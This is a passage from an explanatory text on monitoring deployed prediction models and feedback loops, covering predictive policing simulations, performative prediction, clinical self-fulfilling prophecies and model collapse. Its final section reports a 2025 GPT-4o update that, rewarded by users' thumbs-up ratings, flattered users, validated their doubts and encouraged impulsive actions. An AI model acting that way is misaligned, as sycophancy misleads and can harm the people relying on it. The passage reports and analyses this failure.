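Only outcomes can show that the relation has changed, and they may take a long time to arrive. Suppose the agency can confirm an overpayment only from tax records that arrive a year after it scores the claim. On 1 July employers start reporting wages directly, and the share of reviews that find an overpayment falls from 30 to 15 percent. The agency calculates this share every quarter, but it won't have all the outcomes for July to September until the end of the following September, 15 months after the change. By then staff will have reviewed 875 claims since the change, and about 131 more people than expected will have faced a needless review.

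Smaller declines take longer to detect. A quarter's 175 reviews have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 30 to 25 percent could easily be chance. The agency would need most of a year's outcomes to detect such a fall, in addition to the year's wait. The wait is much longer in some fields. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months to learn which cancers the first reading had missed.

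In the meantime, organisations can use early signs such as caseworkers' provisional findings, which arrive within weeks, though automation bias may affect them. The agency could also pay to confirm a small random sample of claims early. Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy from the scores alone, but those that still treat a score of 30 percent as a 30 percent risk will miss the change that the agency is waiting to detect.

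An overall rate can also hide a problem in one group. If group B supplied a fifth of the reviews and its success rate halved from 30 to 15 percent, the overall rate would fall only to 27 percent, well within the margin of error. In Tuttle and colleagues' test, the sepsis model would have raised a false alert for 12 percent of all patients who didn't have sepsis, but for 32 percent of those over 69 and 1 percent of those under 34.

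### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

An organisation can find some of these faults before they harm anyone if it runs the model on live cases without showing staff the scores. In the breast cancer study, Google's system found 54.1 percent of cancers on stored images, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. The team then ran it silently at 12 sites on 9,266 cases and found a shift that called for a new threshold. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that a fixed threshold works only while new images resemble the ones used to set it.

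Silent trials can also compare a model with the people already doing the job. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes an eight-month trial in South Birmingham in which software read mammograms alongside the usual two human readers and the team examined the disagreements. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the scores. The agency also won't learn the outcomes of claims that only the model would have chosen, unless staff review some of them anyway.

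The next step is a staged release. In the first quarter, the agency might let the model choose 35 of the 175 reviews while the old method chooses the rest from the same pool of claims. Any outside change would affect both, so a difference between their results would point to the model. The agency could agree to halt the release if the model found fewer than 5 overpayments. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail this test about 1 time in 100, and a model no better than random selection would fail about 73 times in 100. The test is too small to compare groups, so the agency should gradually increase the model's share and repeat the comparison at each stage. Starting with one local office would be simpler, but the sepsis model's thresholds of 14 and 37 show that results at one site may reveal little about another.

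Rollback means returning to the previous version. The agency has to keep the old model, its threshold and the code that prepares its data, and check from time to time that they still work together. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study kept the original sepsis model running in the background after the switch, which gave them a continuous comparison. Rollback doesn't undo decisions staff have already made. It also won't help if both versions depend on the same faulty wage data, in which case the agency may have to stop using any model and fall back on another process.

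### Alarms that lead to action

Leest and colleagues describe how engineers often invent alarm rules as they go and record them only in chat messages or private notes. A rule might, for example, send an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. When the alert arrives, a colleague may not know why the rule exists or what to do.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. In one example, visits by younger users to a shopping site suddenly drop, which sets off an alarm in a model that predicts which customers will leave. If an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers explains the drop, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model should be retrained. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, retraining on them would make the model worse. The drift figure is the same in all three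 cases, so the engineer also needs the advertising calendar, news of competitors and the error logs.

Too many alarms will wear people out. If the agency checks 20 measures a week and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, staff will face about one a week. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent would reduce that to about one a year, but the checks would miss more small changes. The agency can keep the strictest responses for measures that show actual harm, and treat drift as a reason to investigate:

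| Signal | Trigger | Action agreed in advance | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data check | Wages missing from more than 2% of a day's claims | Hold that day's scores and repair the data | Data engineer on duty |
| Input drift | PSI above 0.25 for any feature | Find the cause within five working days | Lead analyst |
| Output drift | Share of claims above the threshold changes by a quarter | Keep reviews at the usual number and check 20 newly flagged claims by hand | Head of the review team |
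| Outcomes | Fewer than 15% of a quarter's reviews find an overpayment | Stop using the model | Director of benefits |
| Groups | One group's share of needless reviews exceeds 1.5 times the other's | Stop using the model | Director of benefits |

The last two triggers come from the success criterion that the agency wrote before training. Each owner needs a deputy, the authority to act without calling a meeting, and a deadline after which the alarm passes to someone more senior. The agency can test the arrangement by feeding the system a file with the wages missing and timing how long it takes before somebody holds back the scores.

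## Feedback loops in which the system chooses its own data

Monitoring a model requires knowing outcomes, and the benefits agency learns them only for the claims its staff review. If the model selects those claims, it also determines which data the agency will use to evaluate and retrain it. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data later used to train or evaluate it.

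Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort such loops by what a decision changes:

- A sampling loop changes who uses the system, as when people with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them.
- An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
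- A feature loop changes the recorded facts about a person, as when a borrower's credit score rises after they repay a loan.
- An outcome loop changes the outcome that the model predicts, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely.
- A model loop changes which cases join the training data, as when police record crime only where they patrol.

Loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system that at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New click data corrected the records, and the error eventually disappeared. In another simulation, the system learned only from people to whom it had recommended the video. It soon made accurate predictions for the more interested group but took much longer for the other group.

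The benefits agency has a model loop, because each year's selective labels help decide which claims it reviews the next year.

### How the agency's records confirm themselves

Last year staff reviewed 400 claims from group A and 300 from group B, and found 40 and 30 overpayments. Suppose the agency divides the next 700 reviews in proportion to those findings. Group A again gets 400 reviews and group B gets 300. The true overpayment rate is 10 percent in both groups, so staff again find about 40 and 30. The findings therefore keep overstating group B's share of overpayments, and a correct claim in group B remains three times as likely to be reviewed as one in group A. If the agency divided the reviews in proportion to the true numbers of overpayments, 800 and 200, group A would get 560 reviews and group B would get 140.

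The split can also drift away from 400 and 300 by chance. If staff happened to find 45 overpayments in group A and 25 in group B, the next split would be 450 and 250, and the agency would have no more reason to return to the old split than to move further from it.

Sending every review to the group with the higher recorded rate does more damage. The agency has recorded overpayments in 0.5 percent of group A's claims and 1.5 percent of group B's, so group B gets all 700 reviews. Staff find 70 overpayments there and none in group A, and the recorded rates become 3.5 percent for group B and zero for group A. The case for concentrating on group B now looks much stronger, while all 800 overpayments in group A go undetected.

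Reviews find an overpayment 10 percent of the time both before and after this change, so the agency can't detect the mistake from that figure. Before the change, it could have noticed the mistake because reviews found overpayments at the same rate in both groups. Afterwards, it has no reviews from group A to compare.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use balls in an urn to represent predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn starts with a red ball for each crime on record in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day follows the same steps:

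1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to area A if the ball is red and to area B if it is black.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of area A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next. Ideally, it would equal area A's true share. In the model, officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is a generous assumption.

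If the two areas have equal crime rates, the correct share is 50 percent. The urn settles on a share that depends on the starting balls and on luck. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 40 red and 30 black, the average final share is 57 percent, and 19 times out of 20 it falls between about 45 and 68 percent. More data won't fix the error, because the number of discoveries in each area reflects how often the officer went there.

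Now suppose that a visit uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent of the time in area B. If x is the share of red balls, the chance that the next added ball is red is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)).

When x is 50 percent, the formula gives a 47.6 percent chance of adding a red ball, which is area A's true share of crime. But adding balls at that rate pushes x below 50 percent, so the officer visits area A less often and the chance of adding a red ball falls further. The formula gives a result below x for every x between 0 and 100 percent, so a difference of one percentage point eventually sends the officer only to area B.

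With 35 balls of each colour at the start, the red share would typically take about 47,000 visits to fall to 40 percent, or nearly 130 years at one visit a day. For many years, luck would matter more than the difference in crime. The loop runs faster if the crime rates differ more. It also runs faster if the system discards old records, because the neglected area's past discoveries disappear and few new ones replace them. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, where the busier one should have received 57 percent of the police. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier area's share approached 100 percent.

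### What residents' reports change

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from either area wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight that the system gives to discoveries and w_r the weight it gives to reports, with the two adding up to 1. If the true crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, and residents report crime in proportion to them, the average weight added to the urn each day is

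- Area A: λ_A × (w_d × x + w_r)
- Area B: λ_B × (w_d × (1 − x) + w_r)

The urn settles where area A's part of the total equals x. With equal weights and crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, x is 46.4 percent, close to the correct 47.6. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, x is 26.8 percent, well below the correct 33.3. Reports therefore keep the police from abandoning area A, but it still gets too few visits. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback does little harm when the areas have similar crime rates, but that predictions are also of little use then.

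Crime reports may also depend on policing. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites research by Desmond and colleagues which found that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A system that relied on those calls would have shown a drop in crime.

### Discounting discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that depends on how often police visit each area. Let p be the chance that the officer goes to area A. Discoveries from area A enter the data at a rate of p × λ_A, and those from area B at (1 − p) × λ_B. The correction keeps each discovery from area A with probability 1 − p and each one from area B with probability p. The rates become

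- Area A: p × (1 − p) × λ_A
- Area B: (1 − p) × p × λ_B

Both contain the factor p × (1 − p), so it cancels when the system compares the areas, leaving the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B.

For example, if both areas have a crime rate of 10 percent and area A gets 900 of 1,000 visits, police discover 90 crimes there and 10 in area B. The system keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the 10, which leaves 9 from each. Instead of discarding 82 of the 100 records, it could keep them all and divide by the chance of a visit, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. The same reweighting turned the agency's 40 and 30 overpayments into the correct totals of 800 and 200. Reports from residents don't depend on patrols in this model, so they need no reweighting.

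The correction can't help if nobody visits an area, because there are no discoveries to reweight. If an area gets one visit in a hundred, each discovery there counts as 100, and the estimate will swing widely from month to month. The method also corrects only for where officers go. If they record twice as many offences per visit in one area for the same behaviour, that difference will remain in the estimate. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rates.

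### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

PredPol, later called Geolitica, sold one of the best-known predictive policing systems. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in each one at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum covers past crimes recorded there at times tᵢ. Each one raises the forecast by θω at first, and the effect then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula treats a crime that police found because they were patrolling in the same way as one that a victim reported.

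In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. According to Isaac, the survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city, while police records were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The American Mathematical Society points out that this disparity appeared even though the simulation assumed extra patrols would find no extra crime. The disparity came from the original records, so it isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

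Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop by assuming a 20 percent chance that police would discover additional crime in a targeted square. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would occur in the squares it had already targeted.

PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crime. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights group where both researchers worked, replies that the researchers needed a crime that could be measured independently of the police. The survey shows where drug users live, which may not be where they take drugs. The feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, but it does assume that patrols add crimes to the records.

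*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol with the method it was meant to improve on, hot-spot policing, which uses simpler maps of past crimes. Over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest average gap in police numbers between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods. Oakland's result may therefore not hold in other cities, and abandoning the software might not remove the loop.

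### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared target areas chosen by an algorithm with those chosen by human analysts. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps of 20 small areas, with the algorithm or an analyst randomly assigned to choose them. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

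This is useful evidence about the immediate effect of switching from analysts to the algorithm, but weak evidence about a feedback loop. The methods alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The trial also can't show whether arrests were already biased under the analysts. Its algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, instead of drug offences. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for a system that used arrests or offences over which police have more discretion. They also have a possible conflict of interest, because Brantingham and Mohler had worked on the trial's main study, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* reports that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

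A year-long experiment in Pittsburgh was also encouraging. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, report 25.3 percent less serious violent crime in predicted hot spots that received extra patrols than in similar ones that didn't. They found no evidence of excessive arrests of minorities. Police policy called for officers to engage with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and the researchers stress that the results depended on this approach. The extra patrols also alternated weekly between the two halves of each police zone, so no hot spot received them two weeks in a row, whereas an ordinary deployment might keep sending officers back to the same place.

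The strongest evidence of a racial effect comes from a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 it added two types of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the map squares that officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old forecasts in the background. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) could therefore compare squares that police were told to patrol with similar squares that they would have been told to patrol under the old forecasts. The patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares, but they also widened the racial gap in arrests for serious violence and traffic incidents. The gap for serious violence widened because arrests of white people fell. The gap for traffic incidents widened apparently because police arrested more Black people.

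Jabri's results also help reconcile the Oakland simulation with the Los Angeles trial. If patrols deter burglary, the next forecast for that area will fall and police will tend to move elsewhere. If patrols uncover traffic offences and the system counts them, the forecast will rise and police will tend to return. The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime in the data.

None of these studies followed a deployed system long enough to see whether its forecasts drifted from the true pattern of crime. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol's real forecasts and found racial and economic disparities in the neighbourhoods they targeted. But it couldn't establish whether officers had gone to those places or whether the forecasts had led to particular arrests. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the later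 data resulted from the forecasts.

Police still use predictive systems. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England as a deployed example. In the United States, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and suggest drivers for local police to stop. If the units used the results of those stops in later predictions, they would create a loop like the benefits agency's, with no outcomes for drivers whom police never stopped.

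### Reviewing some cases at random

The surest way to weaken a model loop is to choose some of the cases at random. In the urn model, an officer who went to a random area each day would eventually learn the true crime rates. An organisation can get much of this benefit by choosing only a small share of cases at random.

Suppose 30 percent of the claims the benefits agency's model selects contain overpayments, and the agency sets aside 70 of its 700 reviews for claims drawn at random. It finds 189 overpayments in the 630 claims the model selects and about 7 in the random ones, for a total of 196 instead of 210. The agency therefore misses 14 more overpayments a year, worth £2,100 if they average £150 each, and reviews 14 more people whose claims are correct.

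In return, the agency gets its first estimate of what it is missing. Every claim has the same chance of a random review, 70 in 10,000, so each overpayment found this way represents about 143. Seven of them, or 10 percent of the claims reviewed, imply about 1,000 overpayments a year. That rate has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the true total could be between about 300 and 1,700. After five years of random reviews, the margin would shrink to about 3 points if the rate hadn't changed.

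Comparing the groups takes longer. A simple random draw would include only about 14 claims a year from group B, so the agency should draw 35 from each group and weight the results when it estimates the total. If group B had three times group A's rate, the agency would need about three years to have an 85 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The agency must also keep the random reviews separate in its records. If it still sends the other 630 reviews to group B, choosing claims there without regard to risk, staff will find about 7 overpayments in group A and 133 in group B over two years. If the agency adds these to its training data and treats unreviewed claims as correct, the model will learn that 95 percent of overpayments come from group B. Dividing each group's overpayments by its number of reviews gives the correct rate, which is 10 percent in both groups (7 out of 70 and 133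 out of 1,330).

Random checks are harder to justify in policing. If targeted patrols prevent violence, as they seem to have done in Pittsburgh, moving a tenth of them to random places could leave some people unprotected. It would also send police to places with no particular need for them. Police could instead check their forecasts against surveys that ask residents about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported. Such surveys cost money and people may not answer honestly, but they can cover neighbourhoods that officers rarely visit.

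## Feedback loops in which predictions change what happens

The benefits agency can find what its model misses by reviewing claims at random, because each claim is already either overpaid or correct before the review. Other outcomes depend on the prediction. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges more interest, the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which change the data or outcome they are about when they are used.

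The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, whereas acting on a self-defeating prediction makes the outcome less likely. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, fewer will return than predicted, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

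The benefits agency could create a self-defeating loop too. Suppose it writes to everyone whose claim scores above 20 percent, asking them to check the wages they declared. Among claims that score 30 percent, the letters halve the overpayment rate to 15 percent. The agency retrains its model on these results, and the same claims now score 15 percent, so it stops sending the letters. The overpayment rate goes back to 30 percent, and the next retraining starts the letters again. No score for these claims can be right, because a score above 20 percent triggers letters that lower the rate to 15 percent, while any other score leaves the rate at 30 percent. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case in which retraining alternates between two answers forever.

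### Deaths that make a model look accurate

Self-fulfilling predictions are most dangerous when they lead doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients, so the retrained model gives them no chance of survival. If ECMO then improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would never find out.

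A standard accuracy check may not reveal this kind of harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts treating only those a model predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

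Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the first group would still survive, but only 20 of the second. The table compares this model with one that selects people for a new drug to prevent heart attacks. Without the drug, 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people would have a heart attack. Giving it to the high-risk group cuts their heart attacks from 40 to 15.

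| Use of the model | Deaths or heart attacks before | After | AUC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor prognosis | 100 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Give a drug to people at high risk | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, rises when the outcomes of the two groups diverge and falls when they converge. A hospital that relied on the AUC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Their simulations produced harmful models without assuming extreme treatment effects.

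They suggest that successful treatment might also help explain poor results such as those of the Epic sepsis model in Michigan. It probably explains little in that case, because doctors had already promptly treated most of the sepsis patients the model flagged.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is more informative than measures like the AUC, but researchers check it much less often. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment can stay calibrated afterwards only if each group's treatment stayed the same or made no difference to outcomes. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore had no effect on outcomes, which makes it useless for choosing treatments.

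Retraining removes this warning, because a new radiotherapy model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which matches what the hospital now observes. The hospital would then go on withholding the treatment that could help these patients.

### Predictions about coma patients

Doctors faced this problem long before they had machine learning. When a patient remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors and relatives may decide to withdraw life support because the prognosis is poor. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because the patient dies. Some of these patients would have died anyway, so *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Hospital records can't show which patients would have survived,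 so a model trained on them will treat all these deaths as evidence that recovery was impossible.

Researchers can check a prognosis by studying patients whose doctors continued treatment. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, and whose doctors didn't withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. In first-week tests, an absence of certain eye reflexes had wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 5 of the 29 tested patients who did well, and abnormal brain waves had done so in 2 of 19.

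Combining tests and waiting longer worked better. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, and none had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true rate of good outcomes could still be as high as one in five. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy in which withdrawal had little or no influence on the results. Those studies also found no false alarms when two recommended signs agreed.

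The study excluded another 39 patients because doctors had withdrawn their treatment early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care, which suggests that few of them could have recovered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because doctors and families knew the test results, which may have influenced later care. Still, the evidence supports using several tests and repeating them. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment after a severe brain injury.

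### What repeated retraining does

A hospital or company that notices its predictions drifting away from outcomes will usually retrain the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens if it does so again and again, using the equation

next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

- The stable signal is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and the signal might be the video's quality.
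- α is the strength of the signal's effect on the outcome.
- β is the strength of the current prediction's effect. It is positive if predictions are self-fulfilling, as when the platform gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch for longer. It is negative if they are self-defeating.
- δ is a penalty on large predictions, which the developer chooses.

The numerator is the average outcome while the current model is in use. A model trained only to minimise squared error would predict that average. With the penalty, training minimises (prediction − outcome)² + δ × prediction², so the model predicts the average divided by 1 + δ.

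The table starts from a prediction of 0, with the signal and α both equal to 1.

| β | δ | First four new predictions | Prediction settles at | Actual outcome at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

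When the predictions settle, they do so at

α × stable signal / (1 + δ − β).

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so the distance shrinks only if the absolute value of β is smaller than 1 + δ. A developer can therefore stabilise a strong loop by raising the penalty.

A stable loop can still produce inaccurate predictions. In the third row, the model settles on a prediction of 2 while the outcome is 4, and more retraining won't remove the error. Hardt shows how to correct for the penalty if β is known, but here the correction gives −2, which is no better as a forecast. Although −2 is a stable point of the original equation without the penalty, retraining without the penalty would move away from it. In the first row, the prediction is accurate, but half of the outcome comes from the model's influence. Someone who took the prediction as a measure of the video's quality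 would overestimate that quality by a factor of two.

Hardt's main result depends on several assumptions:

- Some part of the outcome is independent of the model, and the model's influence adds to it in proportion to the prediction. Hardt extends the result to some curved relationships.
- The signal and the values of α and β stay the same over time.
- β is the same for every case. If it varies, predictions can still settle, but they may no longer be in proportion to the signal.
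- Every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, although some may become rarer.
- There is enough data, and the model is flexible enough, to find the best prediction in each round. Hardt also covers one type of model that learns from a single new case at a time.

The hypothetical ECMO hospital breaks the rule of proportional influence because a small change in the prediction, from 10 to 9 percent, removes the treatment altogether. The benefits agency's letters break the rule in the same way.

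### Weak influence and stable models

An earlier result needs no stable signal, but it requires the model to have only a weak influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues use ε for the largest change in the data that a one-unit change in the model's parameters can cause. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and let L limit how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining then converges on a single stable model if

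ε < γ/L.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that for repeated retraining to converge, each round must improve the model by more than the resulting change in the data sets it back. If the model influences the data too strongly, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that most earlier work on convergence to stable models also limited how strongly the data could respond to the model.

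Without a penalty, Hardt's equation gives a similar limit, because |β| must be smaller than 1. The advance is that a penalty can control much stronger influence, as long as the signal exists and the other assumptions hold.

Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from the best one. A stable model makes the smallest errors on the data that its own use produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the published forecast. With suitable numbers, a stable model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, and heads comes up 75 percent of the time. The model with the lowest average squared error forecasts 83 percent, which raises the true chance to 77 percent. This forecast is further from the true chance, but the coin is more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

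Improving a score this way would be bad if the predictions were about people instead of coins. A system can be stable and have low error but still treat people badly. For example, a lender that cared only about prediction error could benefit from pushing borrowers who might not repay into default, because a certain default is easier to predict than an uncertain repayment.

### Recommendation systems

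Hardt's result suits recommendations because a platform mainly needs to put videos in the right order. If β is the same for all videos, the predictions become proportional to the signal, so the order is correct even if the numbers are too high. Suppose a click depends 90 percent on where the platform displays a video and 10 percent on its quality. Hardt shows that repeated retraining will still settle on quality, but it would take 22 rounds to remove 90 percent of the initial error because each round removes only a tenth of what remains.

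For rankings, a developer can also rescale the predictions after each round so that their overall size stays the same. Hardt proves that this eventually recovers the order set by the signal, however strong the positive feedback, unless the starting predictions are exactly the reverse of the signal.

The ranking can be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. Suppose that without promotion, people would watch video A for 1 minute and video B for 2. If β is 0.5 for both, the predictions settle at 2 and 4, so B ranks higher. If β is 0.8 for A, perhaps because its usual audience follows recommendations more often, A's prediction settles at 5 and A ranks above B. This loop could permanently favour creators whose audiences respond more to promotion, even though every prediction matched the observed watch time.

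The stable signal could also be something other than quality, since anything that holds people's attention without the platform's help would do, including outrage. If recommendations gradually change viewers' tastes, the signal is no longer independent of the model. Hardt's result is a mathematical argument that these loops don't always amplify their own errors, but it doesn't measure what any real platform has done.

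A developer could estimate β by dividing each change in the prediction by the change before it. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so β is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. But if viewers' interests or the supply of videos changed between rounds, the estimate would reflect those changes as well as the platform's influence.

### Language models trained on generated text

Language models learn from large collections of text, and a growing amount of that text comes from other language models. Repeatedly training on model-generated text could lead to model collapse, in which rare words and ideas disappear and the output deteriorates. Hardt cites 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues that found such deterioration.

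Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing, and each model learns its vocabulary only from 1,000 words generated by the previous one. The first batch has a 37 percent chance of not containing the word. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn the word, and neither can any of its successors.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse isn't inevitable if developers keep the real data and add the generated text to it. In the example, the rare word would stay in the training set because the original writing is still there, even if some generated batches left the word out. Hardt groups this with other work showing that fresh or retained real data can stabilise training.

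Hardt's equation applies the idea of a stable signal to text. If a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round of training multiplies the difference between the model and the real text by λ. The difference shrinks by more than half in seven rounds if 10 percent of the text is real, but takes 69 rounds to halve if only 1 percent is.

Keeping all the old text slows this correction. If developers add equal amounts of real and generated text to a growing pool each round, then once the pool is large, the number of rounds must grow about 100-fold to reduce the difference to a tenth. If only a tenth of each addition is real, the number must grow about 10-billion-fold. The slowdown matters most when the pool starts with a serious error. If the pool starts with representative human writing, keeping that writing preserves information that later batches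 might lose.

As of 2026, collapse therefore looks avoidable. But Hardt assumes unlimited data, so no word can vanish by chance, and a model trained only on its own output stays the same. This means the equation can't be used to estimate how much real text prevents collapse when samples are limited. Hardt also assumes that real text remains available for every subject. Developers would have to identify this text among generated material, and it would stop being an independent signal if people increasingly copied the style of language models.

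### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a model update in which learning from users' reactions had gone wrong. The update made GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

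OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This update added a reward based on whether users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but people may rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model's memory of past conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

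OpenAI's model did well in tests before launch, both on prepared questions and with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had encouraged the flattery. As with the benefits agency's mislabelled files, the test couldn't expose a fault it shared with the training data. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user results and released the model.

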